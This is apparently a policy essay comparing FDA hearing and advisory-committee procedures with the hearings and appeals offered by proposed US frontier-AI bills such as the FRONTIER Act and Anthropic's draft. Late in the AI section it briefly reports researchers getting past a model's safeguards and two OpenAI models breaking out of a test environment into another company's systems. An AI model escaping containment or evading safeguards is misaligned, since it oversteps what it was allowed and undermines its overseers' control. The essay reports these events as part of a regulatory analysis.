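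At the two-day hearing in June 2011, about three dozen doctors, nurses, patients and relatives spoke, overwhelmingly in Avastin's favour, according to BioWorld. The panel still voted six to zero for withdrawal. The manufacturer, Genentech, wanted to compare Avastin with other drugs that the FDA had treated more leniently, but the agency refused to consider them, saying that a mistake with one drug would not justify repeating it with another. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval on 18 November, almost five months after the hearing (Karst (2011), in *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*).

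Avastin's case took 11 months from proposal to decision, while Makena's took 30 under essentially the same rules, so the rules alone cannot explain why Makena took so long. The FDA granted a hearing to Genentech, Avastin's maker, within six weeks of the request, but took ten months to grant one for Makena.

### The 2022 reform and Pepaxto

Congress shortened the procedure in a law enacted on 29 December 2022, too late to affect Makena. A company can now appeal in writing to the Commissioner, or to someone the Commissioner appoints, and ask for a meeting, but it no longer gets a hearing like the one Covis had. The FDA must invite public comments and publish a response to them. It must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks, unless one has already considered the issues.

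The new law makes part of the separation of functions compulsory. Anyone the Commissioner appoints to decide the appeal must neither have taken part in the proposed withdrawal nor work under anyone who did.

The FDA first used this procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the bone marrow cancer multiple myeloma. It approved the drug in February 2021 after signs of the disease receded in 23 of 97 patients who had already tried at least four other treatments. Ten weeks later, the manufacturer, Oncopeptides, sent the agency the main results of a confirmatory trial with 495 patients.

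The FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide)* (2024) reports that patients taking Pepaxto in the trial went a median of 6.9 months before their cancer got worse, compared with 4.9 months for those on a rival drug, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the Pepaxto patients lived for a median of only 19.7 months, compared with 25.0 for the others. That gap could also have been due to chance, but it is alarming for a cancer drug.

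Oncopeptides then reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group as having got worse, which made the first result significant. Peter Marks, the head of the biologics centre, decided the appeal and rejected the new analysis because the company had chosen it after seeing the data. He added that even a real delay of two months would not outweigh a possible loss of five months of life.

The shorter procedure still allowed a close look at the evidence. Oncopeptides claimed that Pepaxto helped patients aged 75 and over who had not had a stem cell transplant. After meeting both sides, Marks asked for more data on these patients. He found that those on the rival drug had been sicker at the start, with a median of three earlier treatments instead of two and more kidney problems, which could explain the whole difference in results.

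The public played a much smaller part than in Makena's case. Only four people or groups commented, and three of them wanted to keep the drug. Marks withdrew Pepaxto's approval on 23 February 2024, seven and a half months after the proposal. Sutter, Pham and Naran (2024), in *Oncopeptides’ Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures*, call this the fastest such withdrawal yet.

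The comparison looks different if the count starts when the FDA received the disappointing results, or in Makena's case when the trial failed:

| | Avastin (breast cancer) | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results to proposal | 13 months | At least 18 months | 26 months |
| Proposal to decision | 11 months | 30 months | 7.5 months |
| Total | 24 months | More than 48 months | 33.5 months |
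| On sale during the dispute | Yes | Yes | No |

Counted this way, Avastin's case was faster than Pepaxto's, even with a public hearing. Some of the work on Pepaxto came before the formal proposal, including an advisory committee's 14-to-2 vote against the drug in September 2022. Oncopeptides also delayed the case somewhat by asking the FDA to withdraw the approval in October 2021 and then changing its mind in January 2022.

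Pepaxto was also an easy first test. Oncopeptides had stopped selling it in the United States in October 2021, so the company earned nothing there from the delay, and patients could already no longer buy the drug. A company with a profitable drug would have more reason to use every step of the process.

In draft guidance from December 2024, the FDA said it intends to convene an advisory committee whenever it considers a withdrawal of this kind, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*. Outside experts will therefore probably still examine the evidence in public, but perhaps before the company has received the formal case against its drug.

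Most of Makena's 30 months passed before the hearing began, while the FDA decided whether to hold one and then prepared for it. Congress could have set a deadline for starting the public hearing, but it removed the hearing instead. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that Congress set no deadlines for the steps that replaced it.

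## Advisory committees and the public's place in drug decisions

The Makena panel met because a company was fighting to keep its drug's approval. When the FDA is first deciding whether to approve a drug, an advisory committee meeting is usually the public's only chance to hear outside experts question the evidence. The FDA can generally choose whether to hold one.

### How a committee works

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, each covering a field such as cancer drugs or vaccines. It tends to consult one when an application raises a difficult scientific question, such as whether to trust an unusual trial design. If it approves a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting a committee, it must write a summary of its reasons, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*. Writing a summary takes far less work than holding a meeting. The FDA can also cancel a planned meeting.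 In June 2025 it told Capricor that a meeting on deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, was no longer necessary, as MedCity News reported. It declined to approve the therapy the next month.

In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the two committees that review opioid painkillers. Each has 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. The FDA can add temporary members who know the disease in question, and a drug industry representative may also sit on the committee without a vote.

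Before each meeting, members disclose their relevant investments, grants and consulting work, and their families' financial interests. The FDA relies on what they report and does not check other sources. A member with a financial conflict cannot take part unless the FDA grants a waiver, either because it needs that person's expertise or because the interest is too small to matter. The agency must publish each waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. The FDA also looks for relationships that might make a member seem biased, and it can let such a member take part without telling the public.

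Between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations for 17 advisory committee meetings on opioids and related drugs. Members stepped aside 15 times, and the FDA granted one conflict-of-interest waiver, to someone who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. Waivers were more common on the cancer drugs committee, which received 24 for 673 invitations. These numbers are fairly low, but outsiders cannot tell whether the FDA applies a consistent standard. The agency withdrew its guidance on judging financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after the passage of a law requiring such guidance.

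The FDA finally held a meeting on deramiocel on 29 July 2026, after Capricor had resubmitted its application. In its notice, *Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee July 29, 2026 Meeting Announcement* (2026), the agency set aside 90 minutes for public speakers, who had to apply by 15 July, and said it might hold a lottery if too many people applied. Written comments had to arrive by 20 July to reach the committee, and later ones went only to the FDA. The agency promised to publish its briefing papers only two business days before the meeting, on 27 July. A doctor who found a mistake in them could have been too late to tell the committee unless she already had a speaking slot.

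At a typical meeting, the company and the FDA's staff present their evidence, the members question both, and the public speaks. The members then discuss the FDA's questions and usually vote. Public speakers are not parties and cannot question the company. At the opioid meetings, several speakers said that the company had paid for their travel or lodging. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose such payments but does not require it.

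The wording of the question put to an advisory committee can matter a great deal. In April 2026 the FDA asked its cancer committee whether a trial of the breast cancer drug camizestrant had demonstrated a "clinically meaningful benefit", according to CancerNetwork's *FDA ODAC Votes No to Camizestrant for HR+/HER2– ESR1 Advanced Breast Cancer* (2026). That question is narrower than whether to approve the drug, and the committee's vote does not bind the FDA.

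### How often the FDA follows the vote

Researchers from New York University and Yale studied 376 FDA advisory committee meetings held between 2008 and 2015 for the Milbank Quarterly, a health policy journal. According to RAPS, the FDA's final action went against the committee's advice 22% of the time, in about 83 cases. In three-quarters of those, the FDA was stricter than a committee that had voted in favour. In the other quarter, about 21 cases, it was more lenient.

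A later study by Daval and colleagues at Harvard, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (JAMA Health Forum, 2023), examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found nearly the reverse. The FDA's actions matched 88% of votes overall. The agency approved new drugs after 97% of favourable votes but refused them after only 67% of unfavourable ones.

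The two studies may differ because the FDA often refuses a drug at first and approves it after another trial. If the committee voted in favour, researchers who stop counting before the approval will record a disagreement, even though the FDA later followed the vote. The FDA would also later approve some drugs it had refused after unfavourable votes, perhaps on better evidence than the committee saw. So the 67% figure does not mean that the FDA simply overruled its experts a third of the time.

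The FDA approves few products against a committee's advice. Daval put the number at about one a year from 2010 to 2021, according to AJMC, a health care publication. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that 3D Communications, a consulting firm, counted six such approvals of drugs, biologics and medical devices between 2017 and 2022.

These figures don't measure how much the committees influence the FDA. Members read the staff's analysis before they vote, so when they agree with the agency, that analysis may have persuaded them. The FDA also chooses which drugs they see. It had sent a committee 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and 59% of those it approved in 2011, compared with 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021.

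### Aducanumab

The best-known case of approval against a committee's advice is aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two nearly identical trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested that neither would succeed. With more data, one trial showed that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, but the other still showed no benefit.

The FDA took the application to its neurology committee in November 2020. It presented the evidence favourably in a briefing document written jointly with Biogen, although one of its own statisticians disagreed. The agency asked whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given that the other had failed. Ten of the 11 voting members said no and the last was uncertain.

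In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, on different grounds. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA decided this was reasonably likely to slow the disease, which was enough for accelerated approval. But its staff had told the committee they were not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit, so the members never voted on the grounds the FDA used to approve the drug.

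Three members resigned. One of them, Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, told the New York Times that this "might be the worst approval decision that the FDA has made" in his memory, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

The FDA's theory about amyloid later gained some support. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a large trial and received full approval in 2023. That result does not show that aducanumab worked, and Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 without finishing its confirmatory trial. The FDA's procedural mistake is clearer than any scientific one, because it could have asked the same experts about amyloid before relying on it.

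### The committees in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs. He called the panels redundant and said they took a tremendous amount of work, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He wanted committees to study questions that affect many companies, such as what trials of Duchenne drugs should measure.

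This is a good use of experts, because settling the right measure before a trial begins can prevent years of argument. It does not help determine whether a particular company ran its trial properly.

The FDA had also begun to publish its complete response letters, which explain why it refused to approve a drug and which companies had often described selectively. It released more than 200 old letters in July 2025 and promised in September to publish new ones promptly. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter critical of the agency, replied that the letters contain only the FDA's own thinking, whereas a committee gives the agency outside advice before it decides. Because the letters cover only refusals, they also do little for someone worried about a drug the FDA is about to approve. Robert Califf, who had ordered Makena off the market as commissioner, found Tidmarsh's reasoning "hard to follow",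 according to *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs* in Becker's Hospital Review.

BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven committee reviews in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. Jefferies seems to have counted each drug separately, since one meeting in May covered four. The FDA went against the committee in three of the seven cases, or 43%, up from 16% between 2020 and 2024. With so few cases, one different decision would have moved the 2025 figure by 14 percentage points.

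That year the agency tried another format, holding five "expert panels" that it described as roundtable discussions. FDA officials told GAO that the panels were not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which is meant to keep outside advice independent and open to the public. Critics called the panels on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for menopause one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a non-profit health research centre, told BioSpace that the organizers seemed not to want "any real difference of opinion".

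After July 2025, no committee considered a drug application for nine months. The meetings resumed on 30 April 2026, and by the end of July committees had considered at least four applications, including deramiocel. These are the votes on either side of the gap for which the FDA's decision is known:

| Product and use | Committee's vote | FDA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rexulti for post-traumatic stress disorder | 10–1 against, July 2025 | Refused, September 2025 |
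| Camizestrant for breast cancer | 6–3 against, April 2026 | Approved, September 2026 |
| Deramiocel for heart disease in Duchenne | 9–3 against, July 2026 | Refused, November 2026 |
| RP1 for advanced melanoma | 10–3 in favour, July 2026 | Approved, August 2026 |

RP1, made by Replimune, is the most interesting of these because the FDA had already refused it twice. Every patient in the main trial had taken RP1 together with another cancer drug, so the agency's staff could not tell which of the two had shrunk the tumours. Replimune reported that 33.6% of patients responded, but the FDA calculated 15.7% in a more cautious analysis.

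Rao (2026) writes in *The FDA AdComm Reboot* that the committee largely accepted the staff's criticisms but voted in favour because patients had few alternatives and a better trial was well under way. She found the testimony of patients and their carers particularly persuasive. The FDA approved RP1 a week later, and the label gives a response rate of 24.2%. The vote probably helped, though the agency's leadership had also changed. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May, after the second refusal.

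The FDA granted camizestrant accelerated approval despite the advisory committee's vote. In the trial, 315 patients whose blood tests showed an ESR1 mutation either switched to the new drug before their cancer had visibly grown or stayed on their existing treatment. Those who switched went a median of 16.0 months before the disease got worse, compared with 9.2 months for the others (Caffrey, 2026, *FDA Approves Camizestrant for ER+, HER2– mBC With ESR1 Mutations*). Some analysts doubted that switching early gave patients any more benefit overall than switching later. Reasonable people could disagree about this, which makes the approval less troubling than that of aducanumab.

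An advisory committee can meet without giving independent advice. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., despite little evidence that the drugs were safe or effective (Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, had reported that the panel would include experts who promoted peptides. FDA staff raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

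In September 2026 the FDA (2026) began recruiting new committee members and consumer representatives nationwide, which suggests it intends to keep using the system. Its plans could easily change again. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the recruitment, has resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner is taking over as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). RAPS reported that Kesselheim and other researchers have suggested that Congress could require committees for certain decisions while leaving the FDA free to consult them more often. This would prevent a new commissioner from ending the practice simply by announcing it.

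### What an outsider can do about an approval

Even if the FDA never convenes an advisory committee, anyone can file a citizen petition asking it to refuse a pending application, change a drug's label or withdraw an approval. The regulations give the agency 180 days to respond, but it can meet that deadline with a letter saying it needs more time. In 2002, medical groups opposed to abortion petitioned the FDA to withdraw its approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, and the agency denied the petition in 2016.

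Drug companies also file citizen petitions, sometimes to keep a cheaper rival off the market. Congress responded in 2007 by generally forbidding the FDA to delay approval of a generic drug because of a petition unless public health requires it. The FDA now has 150 days to answer these petitions, and a letter asking for more time does not count as an answer. So the petitions with a firm deadline are mostly those that affect competitors.

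FDA regulations usually require people to petition the agency before they sue it. They must then show a court that they have standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge the FDA's decisions in 2016 and 2021 to make mifepristone easier to get. Some of the plaintiffs were groups that had petitioned the agency in 2002.

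The doctors who sued did not prescribe mifepristone, but they argued that they might have to treat women with complications from it, which would violate their consciences and take time and money away from other patients. Justice Kavanaugh, who also wrote the opinion in *NRC v. Texas* a year later, wrote that federal law already protects doctors from having to perform abortions against their conscience. He thought the other harms too speculative or too remote. If treating more patients were enough for standing, a doctor could sue over almost any relaxed safety rule. The medical associations also could not get standing by spending their own money to oppose the FDA.

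Kavanaugh accepted that this might leave nobody able to sue, and said that the doctors could take their concerns to the FDA, the President or Congress. The Court did not decide whether the FDA had been right about the drug.

The man with the sleeping pill has a more personal stake than those doctors, but he may still fail to show standing, because he takes the pill for its existing use and approving a second use would not make it more dangerous to him. He would have a better chance if he challenged the FDA's refusal to add a warning to the label. A rival company that expects to lose sales can show an injury much more easily, although it may care about memory lapses only because they help its case. The reactor's neighbour can also show standing much more easily at the NRC.

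### An expert vote or a right to cross-examine

An advisory committee gives the public expert review that an intervenor struggles to afford. A neighbour who intervenes in a nuclear licensing hearing has to find and pay a hydrologist, while the FDA pays a dozen or more specialists to read the evidence on a drug. Committees are also well suited to questions of judgement that cross-examining a statistician would not settle, such as whether dying patients should have access to the melanoma treatment RP1 before anyone knows how well it works.

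Cross-examination would have been more useful on deramiocel, where the dispute was partly about what people did and knew. Capricor changed the main measure of success in its trial after the last patient visit. When the FDA's staff applied an earlier version of the company's plan, the result was no longer statistically significant. Committee members worried that the outcome depended on how the company had handled data from a few patients. A lawyer would ask who had proposed the changes and what results they had seen by then. The members could ask too, but they had one day and no power to demand the company's emails.

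In that case the FDA raised many of the challenges a cross-examiner would have raised. It was sceptical from the start, and in November it accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", according to Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*. The public needs a party with its own lawyer more when the agency and the company agree, because then nobody else presenting the case has a reason to challenge it.

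Aducanumab came close to that situation. The committee saw the weakness in the evidence without any lawyers, but it lacked an intervenor's power to insist on a ruling and appeal against it. When the FDA changed its grounds for approval after the vote, the committee members' only recourse was to resign.

Giving every patient a right to cross-examine drug companies would be a poor solution, because millions of people may take a common drug and rival companies could use the hearings to delay one another. A much smaller change would have addressed the problem with aducanumab. The FDA could have to present any new grounds for approving a drug to its advisory committee before relying on them, which would have required one more meeting in 2021.

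## What hearings and appeals current AI proposals provide

As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted a licensing requirement for frontier models. A US company can build and release one without the kind of permission that a reactor or a new drug needs, so nobody has a statutory right to a hearing on its decision to do so. The government has still restricted particular models, and members of Congress have proposed several laws that would let it do so again under stated rules.

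Those proposals are still far from becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then has to start again.

### What the government has done without a new law

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, numbered 14409 according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). The order set up a voluntary framework under which developers let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. Earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days of early access, but the final order cut this to 30, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration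 and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

The order also disclaimed any power to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mills reports that the department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Anthropic could not verify which of its users were foreign, and the public lost all access.

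On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The government decides which models the public may use, but its framework, reportedly finished in early August, is secret. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it worries more about what a president could do with the same power, such as giving one political party early access to a new model or holding back a rival of a company his family has invested in.

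The administration says there is no licensing requirement, and the order states this expressly. Akin Gump reads the order as showing a preference for working with companies voluntarily. On this view, Commerce used an existing export power against Anthropic, while OpenAI agreed to a request and got clearance 12 days later.

The administration has a point legally about OpenAI, which could have refused. But refusing would have been risky two weeks after Anthropic's customers had lost access. Agreeing also had a drawback, because a company that agrees to an informal request may have no decision to appeal. A company that the FDA turns down, by contrast, gets a letter with reasons and can eventually force a formal refusal. The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to fix this soon, objecting that the government has used powers never designed for frontier AI "with no due process for the affected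 company".

### What the FRONTIER Act licenses

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill requires licences for the organizations that check AI developers, which it calls independent verification organizations, but not for the models themselves. To get a licence, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are good enough. Expert panels could advise the government on whether to grant or revoke these licences.

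A company would have to hire a licensed evaluator only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. The evaluator would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

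The Secretary could then suspend the model under section 8. This power covers more developers than the evaluators do, because it applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue. The risk must be present or impending, and it must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

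The Secretary could issue an order narrower than a ban, such as one that stops a particular group of people from using a model or allows its use only with a particular safeguard. That would improve on the June export controls, which were aimed at foreigners but cut off everyone.

### The clock for an emergency order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can suspend the model first and explain in writing why there was no warning. The first order is provisional in both cases.

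Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, and both sides use all the time the bill allows:

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The suspension takes effect |
| 10 | 11 March | The developer's last chance to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | 10 April | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
| 45 | 15 April | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
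| 135 | 14 July | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by applying quickly for a hearing. The order lasts at most seven days after the Secretary decides the hearing, so a developer that applies on 1 March could be free of it by 7 April. If the developer doesn't apply, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten days are over.

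This is much faster than the FDA, which took ten and a half months after proposing to withdraw Makena just to grant a hearing. But Makena stayed on sale throughout the dispute, while a suspended model would be unavailable from the first day.

The bill handles official delay well. The Secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing is decided, and cannot replace an expired provisional order with another on the same facts. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the suspension ends. At the FDA, by contrast, a new drug stays off the market until the agency answers, which left Vanda waiting for years.

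The short deadline could also produce bad decisions. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether a model that nobody fully understands could help kill more than 50 people, while a licensing board has 135 days to decide contentions about a new reactor, a type of machine that engineers have studied for decades. An official who is still unsure on day 40 would have to either release a possibly dangerous model or suspend it for another 90 days on weak evidence.

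Final orders have a different weakness because the Secretary can renew them every 90 days, without limit and without a new hearing. Each renewal requires a new written finding, but the developer can only ask the Secretary to lift the order. The Secretary must grant or deny that request within 14 days, and can summarily reject repeated requests that contain nothing new.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

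At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Reactor and drug companies normally carry the burden of proof because they are asking for permission. Under section 8, the government is stopping a developer from doing something otherwise lawful, so it makes sense for the government to carry the burden.

The bill does not define "adequate evidence". The phrase suggests a standard lower than proof that a disaster is more likely than not. Such a standard would be reasonable for a short emergency order but is harder to justify for months of renewals.

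The developer would only have to ask for a hearing to see everything the Secretary relied on, including any technical assessment of the model. This is more generous than reactor licensing, where a neighbour challenging a reactor must get her contention admitted before she receives the company's documents. But the clause makes no exception for classified information, and the Secretary might rely less on intelligence reports if the company could read them.

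Suppose a developer says that a new filter blocks every request for help with a virus, and the government's testers say they got around it in an afternoon. With the test results, the developer's engineers could repeat the attack and show either that it no longer works or that it produces nothing useful. But they may not be able to question the testers, because the bill does not mention witnesses, cross-examination or a public session. It also does not define "hearing", as the Atomic Energy Act did not in 1954.

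The Secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome of the hearing. The Secretary can appoint a hearing officer to run it, but the bill doesn't require that officer to be independent or new to the case. Congress was more careful with drugs in 2022, when it barred anyone involved in a proposed withdrawal of accelerated approval from being appointed to decide the company's appeal. Section 8 could easily include a similar rule.

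The new Under Secretary for AI Security would not be much of a check on the Secretary, who would appoint this official and have to consult them about an emergency order, but could ignore their advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office in one line of its definitions, although the office would have to write most of the rules.

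### When a court could step in

A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order had replaced it, unless the developer claimed that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, was unconstitutional. An argument that the Secretary had misread the test results, for example, would have to wait for the final order.

If the provisional order lapses and no final order follows, the company may never make that argument to a judge. A Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days around its launch, let the order expire and avoid court review. The company would still have had its hearing, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. The public might not have been officially told, because the Secretary only has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

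After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and can appeal that court's judgment to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days. The district court must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for its decision, and the model stays suspended in the meantime unless the judge orders otherwise.

The court would apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, and Vanda's partial victory over the FDA shows how a company can use that test. If a developer submits detailed expert evidence at the hearing, the judges can check whether the Secretary's answer addresses it. A developer that skips the hearing has far fewer grounds for challenging the decision.

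Section 8 would also bar any federal official, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except by this route, and a developer could sue over any attempt to do otherwise. If the June controls on Anthropic were based on that kind of risk, they would have been unlawful under the bill. But a future administration could say it was controlling exports for ordinary national security reasons, and a court would then have to decide what its real reason was.

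### People outside the company

Only the developer can request a hearing under section 8. Nobody else has a right to join it, including people who fear the model or depend on it. The Secretary would represent the people at risk, much as the FDA represents patients when it approves a drug.

An outsider might do slightly better in court. The Hobbs Act lets only a "party aggrieved" challenge a reactor licence, but section 8 has no such limit. A hospital that relied on a suspended model could perhaps sue if it showed standing. But someone who thinks the Secretary should have suspended a model would have no order to challenge, and courts rarely overturn a decision not to act.

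The FRONTIER Act would give the public more of a role before an emergency. The government would have to invite comments on its rules for safety plans and evaluators. Developers would have to publish those plans and a report on each new model, and the largest would also have to publish their evaluators' findings, with sensitive parts removed. Federal officials or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review of excessive redactions, but members of the public could not.

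State attorneys general could also sue the largest developers for breaking the evaluation rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. This power is the closest the bill comes to including an outside party with its own lawyer, but it doesn't extend to the emergency hearing.

### The argument over the FRONTIER Act

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. A sponsor's collection of praise is not a fair sample of opinion, but several of the people quoted had reservations. Bullock saw flaws he wanted fixed, and AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

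Conservatives defended the bill for different reasons. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked that it applies to only a handful of companies. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The most common objection is that states could no longer impose their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. That gap would affect the hearings, because the Secretary may be unable to meet the burden of proof without hearing from, for example, an engineer who knows that her company hid a bad test result.

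*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, observes that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report this as a loss of control, but the Secretary could have suspended the models only after finding that something far worse was imminent.

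Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, days after that incident. It would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Tom's Hardware noted that the bill excludes events during structured testing, so an identical break-in apparently wouldn't trigger the power.

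### Anthropic's draft: persuade a judge first

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress. Its thresholds for harm are about the same as those in the FRONTIER Act, but it reverses the order of events. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

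Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would have to decide personally whether the model was dangerous, whereas a judge under the FRONTIER Act would ask whether the Secretary had acted reasonably. Bazelon thought judges were badly placed to assess the dangers of nuclear waste, and those of a new AI model would hardly be easier to assess.

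The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the department's whole case would be about it. But if the statute lists only the harms of blocking the model, the developer's lawyers could quote it to argue that those harms matter more.

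Critics also object to other parts of the draft. Evaluators would have to register with the government but would not need a licence, so Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim adds that the draft would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In his view, the draft arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. However, he thinks its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

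Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

There is a reasonable case for going to court first. The government had just cut off Anthropic's models without a hearing, and an independent judge is the most obvious protection against an official with a grudge. But a court case takes time, and unless the judge grants a temporary order, people could keep using the model while the two sides argue about whether it can help users build a weapon. The FRONTIER Act's sequence seems better for a real emergency, provided that someone other than the Secretary decides the outcome of the hearing and a court can review a provisional order.

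In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe AI models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

### Bills that control models before release

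Two other bills are closer to the licensing of reactors and drugs, because they would restrict companies before anyone had identified an emergency.

The older proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and no developer could release an advanced system without taking part. The department could demand the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Breaking these rules would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the duty would apply to developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power.

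The bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model even if it did very badly in the tests. The department would give the company a formal report and use the results to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which might include licences. The sponsors present the programme as a way to gather evidence before Congress regulates, and seven years of test results would help Congress write better rules.

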